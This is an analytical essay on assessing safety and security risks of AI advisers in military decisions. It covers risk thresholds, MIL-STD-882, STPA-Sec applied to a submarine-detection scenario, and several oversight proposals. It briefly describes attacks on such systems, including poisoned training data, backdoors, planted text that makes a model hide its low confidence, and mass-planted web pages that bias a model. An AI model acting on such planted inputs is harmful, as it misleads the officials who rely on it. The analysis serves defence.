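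Khlaaf and West stress Starr's view that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept. They accuse AI companies of doing both. The nuclear precedent supports their argument less clearly than they suggest, because Starr worked for the electricity industry's research institute when he proposed his thresholds. Solomon and Nelson found little agreement among about 90 proposed criteria, and the strictest limit on how often a reactor core might melt was about 9,000 times lower than the loosest. The nuclear regulator held workshops and invited public comment, but it took from 1979 to 1986 to settle its goals.

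Governments also cannot simply set acceptable risk at the levels people accepted in the past. Starr used this method in 1969, but Griesmeyer and Okrent objected in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981) that it assumes people understood those risks and would accept them again.

The nuclear goals also left out sabotage. The NRC explained in 1983 that there was no basis for measuring the risk of sabotage, although the agency intended to keep that risk very low.

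Attackers cause a similar problem for thresholds based on testing. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below *p*, testers need *n* trials without a failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Safety integrity level | Highest chance of failure per use | Failure-free trials needed |
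|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

No government could test an AI adviser on 30,000 realistic decisions about war. Even 29 would be hard to find, because historians often disagree about which decision was right. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that assumption fails if an attacker has planted a backdoor.

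MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, tells engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and to reduce the risk from those that remain. The 2012 edition grades each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A table combines the two grades into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high, and the higher the level, the more senior the official who must accept the risk. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, so it remains at least a medium risk even if engineers think it improbable.

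MIL-STD-882 also ranks remedies, with designing out the hazard first and relying on procedures and training last. By that ranking, relying on a person to check the AI's advice is one of the weakest safeguards. But the standard defines a mishap as unintentional harm, which fits faults better than attacks. Nobody can confidently estimate, either, how often an enemy will attack or a rare kind of crisis will occur.

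### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster adoption reply that testing takes time and that soldiers may die in the meantime for lack of better tools. US policy in 2026 largely favors faster adoption. In a June memo, the president told national security agencies to move faster on AI, and the Army secretary said the biggest risk was moving too slowly. Even Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want tighter rules, accept that faster analysis can bring "decisive military advantages" against a strong opponent.

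This reply is strongest where the existing system is also dangerous, as the target database behind the Minab strike was. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that a better average can hide a new kind of catastrophic error. But a rule that doesn't account for how often people already make mistakes could keep a worse system in use.

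Suppose delaying a new system for six more months of testing would lead to 50 battlefield deaths that the system could have prevented. If the testing reduced the chance of a mistaken war that would kill 100,000 people by 1 in 1,000, it would save 100 lives on average. If it reduced the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it would save 10, and the delay would do more harm than good.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but armed forces can avoid part of the dilemma by fielding the system for the job that saves the 50 lives and keeping it out of briefings about war until the tests are complete. This option makes a single rule for all military AI hard to defend. The AI Now Institute supports a moratorium on military uses until rigorous evidence shows that they are safe enough, which would delay logistics software as well as advice on war.

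### One analysis for faults and attacks

Engineers also need a way to find risks they cannot measure. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not require probabilities. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen when every part works but the person or program in control has an inaccurate model of the situation. In 2013 William Young and Leveson proposed a security extension, STPA-Sec, which applies the same approach to failures that someone causes deliberately.

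Suppose a small country listens for submarines with microphones on the floor of a strait. An AI adviser classifies the sounds and writes a summary for the prime minister, who can order the navy to attack.

The analysts begin with the losses the country is unwilling to accept. One is an attack on a harmless vessel, which could start a war. Another is the loss of ships and crews to an attack the navy could have stopped. They then name the conditions that could lead to each loss, such as a prime minister believing that a submarine is about to attack when there is none.

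Next they draw the system as a loop. The prime minister gives orders to the navy, and the navy acts in the strait. The microphones pick up the sounds there, and the adviser summarizes them for the prime minister. The drawing includes what the prime minister believes about the strait, because the orders depend on it.

The analysts then list the ways in which a decision to attack could be unsafe. STPA uses four general forms.

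| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| An order that causes harm | The prime minister orders an attack on a research vessel |
| No order when one is needed | The prime minister holds back while a submarine prepares to fire |
| An order at the wrong time | The prime minister orders an attack before a patrol aircraft can check the contact |
| An order that lasts too long or ends too soon | The order remains in force after analysts have identified the vessel as harmless |

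Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe decision. The security extension adds the question of how somebody could bring it about on purpose. For the attack on the research vessel, the causes might include these:

| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones | The vessel's worn engine sounds like a submarine | An underwater loudspeaker plays a recording of a submarine |
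| Data link | Old data arrive late and look new | An intruder replays old data |
| AI adviser | The training data contain few research vessels | Someone has poisoned the training data |
| Summary | The model leaves out its low confidence | Text planted in another report makes the model leave it out |

The analysts then write a constraint, a rule that the system must obey whatever the cause. For example, the prime minister may not order an attack on the adviser's warning alone. Another source must also have identified a hostile submarine in the same place within the past ten minutes. That source must report separately and share no sensor, data link or model with the adviser. This rule works even if the navy does not know whether it heard a worn engine or a loudspeaker.

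The analysts also have to check whether the rule could cause the other loss. If the second source is a patrol aircraft, fog could ground it, or an enemy could jam its radio and attack while the prime minister waits. They might therefore add that the navy moves its ships out of the strait whenever the second source is unavailable, which would help whether the cause was fog or jamming.

It is uncertain how many more problems a joint analysis finds than separate safety and security reviews. In the 2000s, analysts applied STPA to the US missile defence system. Leveson has reported that they found so many ways for the system to launch an interceptor by accident that its deployment stopped for about six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. This is good evidence that STPA finds problems that checks of individual components miss, but it concerns only accidents.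 The evidence for STPA's security extension consists mainly of worked examples. No published trial seems to have compared teams that analysed an AI military adviser jointly with teams that reviewed its safety and security separately.

The logical argument for joint analysis is stronger. Separate teams could easily miss the weakness in a rule requiring two sensors to agree, because the safety team would see fewer false alarms and the security team would see two well-protected sensors. Keeping the teams separate but having each review the other's remedies would be cheaper and might catch many of the same conflicts.

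STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show whether a system meets a threshold like Starr's. A government would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Who would do the checking

The Pentagon could require this kind of analysis through Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Its definition of failure includes cyberattacks, decoys and supply-chain tampering as well as coding errors and human mistakes.

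The directive does not cover software that only gives advice, apparently because a person still makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that a system that ranks the options narrows the choice before a person sees it.

One proposal would extend a Pentagon directive to cover decision support and make one person accountable for each engagement that involves AI recommendations. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Extending the directive makes sense partly because its definition of failure already covers both faults and attacks. But most of these measures concern targets, and the directive does not bind the White House or the CIA, which would also advise on starting a war. The readable record may also be less useful than it sounds, since some newer models can solve problems without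 writing out their reasoning.

Assaad and Williams propose that trained experts review a system before use, with the power to end the review by rejecting the system. The experts would also specify in advance which events require a new assessment. For a system that advises on war, these might include a new version of the model or the start of a crisis. An independent regulator could make sure that the reviews took place. A government in a hurry would find it harder to overrule a regulator than its own staff, but setting clear standards could be slow, since the nuclear goals took seven years to settle.

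CSET's 2025 recommendations would have commanders decide when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a system. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass exams, and units would renew their certification regularly. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer to record mistakes and report them to a higher authority. These measures would not need a new regulator.

CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and direct data. A commander could therefore allow the software to forecast a missile's path but not an enemy's intentions. These recommendations suit military units better than governments, because an army can remove an operator who fails an exam and no one has that power over a president.

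Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, focus on integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and explain its limits to users. Developers often know little about military or political decisions, and leaders often know little about AI, so integrators have to understand both. In 2024 the same researchers urged better education for developers, and they now want mandatory training for integrators as well.

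They illustrate the need with a case from 2025, when senior US officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The chat accidentally included a journalist because an official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. This ordinary mistake exposed the plans without anyone breaking the encryption. A trained integrator would probably have objected to the use of the app.

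Müller and colleagues offer a ten-part checklist that begins with whether to use AI for the task at all and ends with emergency plans. When a government adapts a commercial language model, for instance, integrators should ask whether someone has planted millions of web pages containing "never attack country X", and whether the training data contain too many accounts of wars that went well. These questions cover a deliberate and an accidental cause of the same kind of bias. The checklist is practical, but there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions about war. Müller and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders can overrule or dismiss integrators.

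| Proposal | Main safeguard | Who would enforce it | How it deals with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | A wider Directive 3000.09, with more testing and stricter purchasing standards | The Pentagon | Lists them beside unintended failures |
| Assaad and Williams | Expert review before use and after specified events | Possibly an independent regulator | Includes security in the safety review |
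| CSET | Limits on use, qualified operators and incident records | Commanders | Mentions deception as a source of skewed data |
| Müller and colleagues | Mandatory training and a checklist | Whoever employs the integrators | Asks about planted data, hacking and foreign influence |

A government could adopt all four proposals, but none clearly requires the same people to analyse faults and attacks together. The simplest improvement would be to add that requirement to the review that Assaad and Williams propose. The reviewers would need access to the supplier's model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this access could be hard to negotiate. The reviewers' records could later help a state show that it had taken reasonable care before a mistaken use of force.

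### Where the goals conflict

CSET wants units to document flaws and mistakes so that others do not repeat them. A report that a model overlooks missile launchers under a certain kind of net would help its developers, but an enemy who obtained the report would learn which nets to use. Secrecy, however, can keep findings from people who need them. After the Minab strike, commanders who were still ordering attacks could not see what investigators had learned. A reasonable compromise would be to tell every user immediately which outputs to distrust, and give the technical details only to the people making the repair. The warning could still leak, so the repair would need a short deadline.

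Logs involve a similar conflict. They would help investigators tell a fault from tampering, but they would record what leaders asked the adviser and when, so a spy who obtained them could learn a great deal about a government's plans for war.

Urgent repairs can make earlier tests unreliable. Suppose engineers find a backdoor and retrain the model over a weekend. The old version is open to a known attack, but the new one may have faults that nobody has looked for, and the earlier test results no longer apply. Müller and colleagues warn that even a supplier's routine updates could "wreak havoc" on a system that depends on the supplier's model. The regular certification that CSET recommends would help, but a full round of tests might take longer than a crisis lasts.

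Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the most important constraints outside the model. In the submarine example, separate software could mark every warning as unconfirmed until the second source reported. This software would not change when the engineers retrained the model, so most of its earlier tests would still be valid. The government could use the new model for routine work until the remaining tests were complete.

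Strict safeguards can also drive people away from the protected system. Müller and colleagues expect that some powerful users who dislike the approved system will bypass it or secretly use a public one. A minister who did this would lose the checks against errors and might reveal sensitive questions to a foreign company. A slightly less restrictive system that ministers would use could be both safer and more secure.

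Emergency controls give attackers another target. Müller and colleagues suggest a central way to shut down the AI adviser, and "stand down" or self-destruct mechanisms for weapons used in the first attacks it recommends. These could stop a mistaken war at the last minute, but an intruder could use them to disable a country's defences. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would make sabotage harder but would slow a genuine emergency stop. How easy the shutdown should be depends on how well the government can manage without the adviser. If its staff regularly practise working directly from the sensor data, a false shutdown would do little harm, and one duty officer could safely be allowed to order one.
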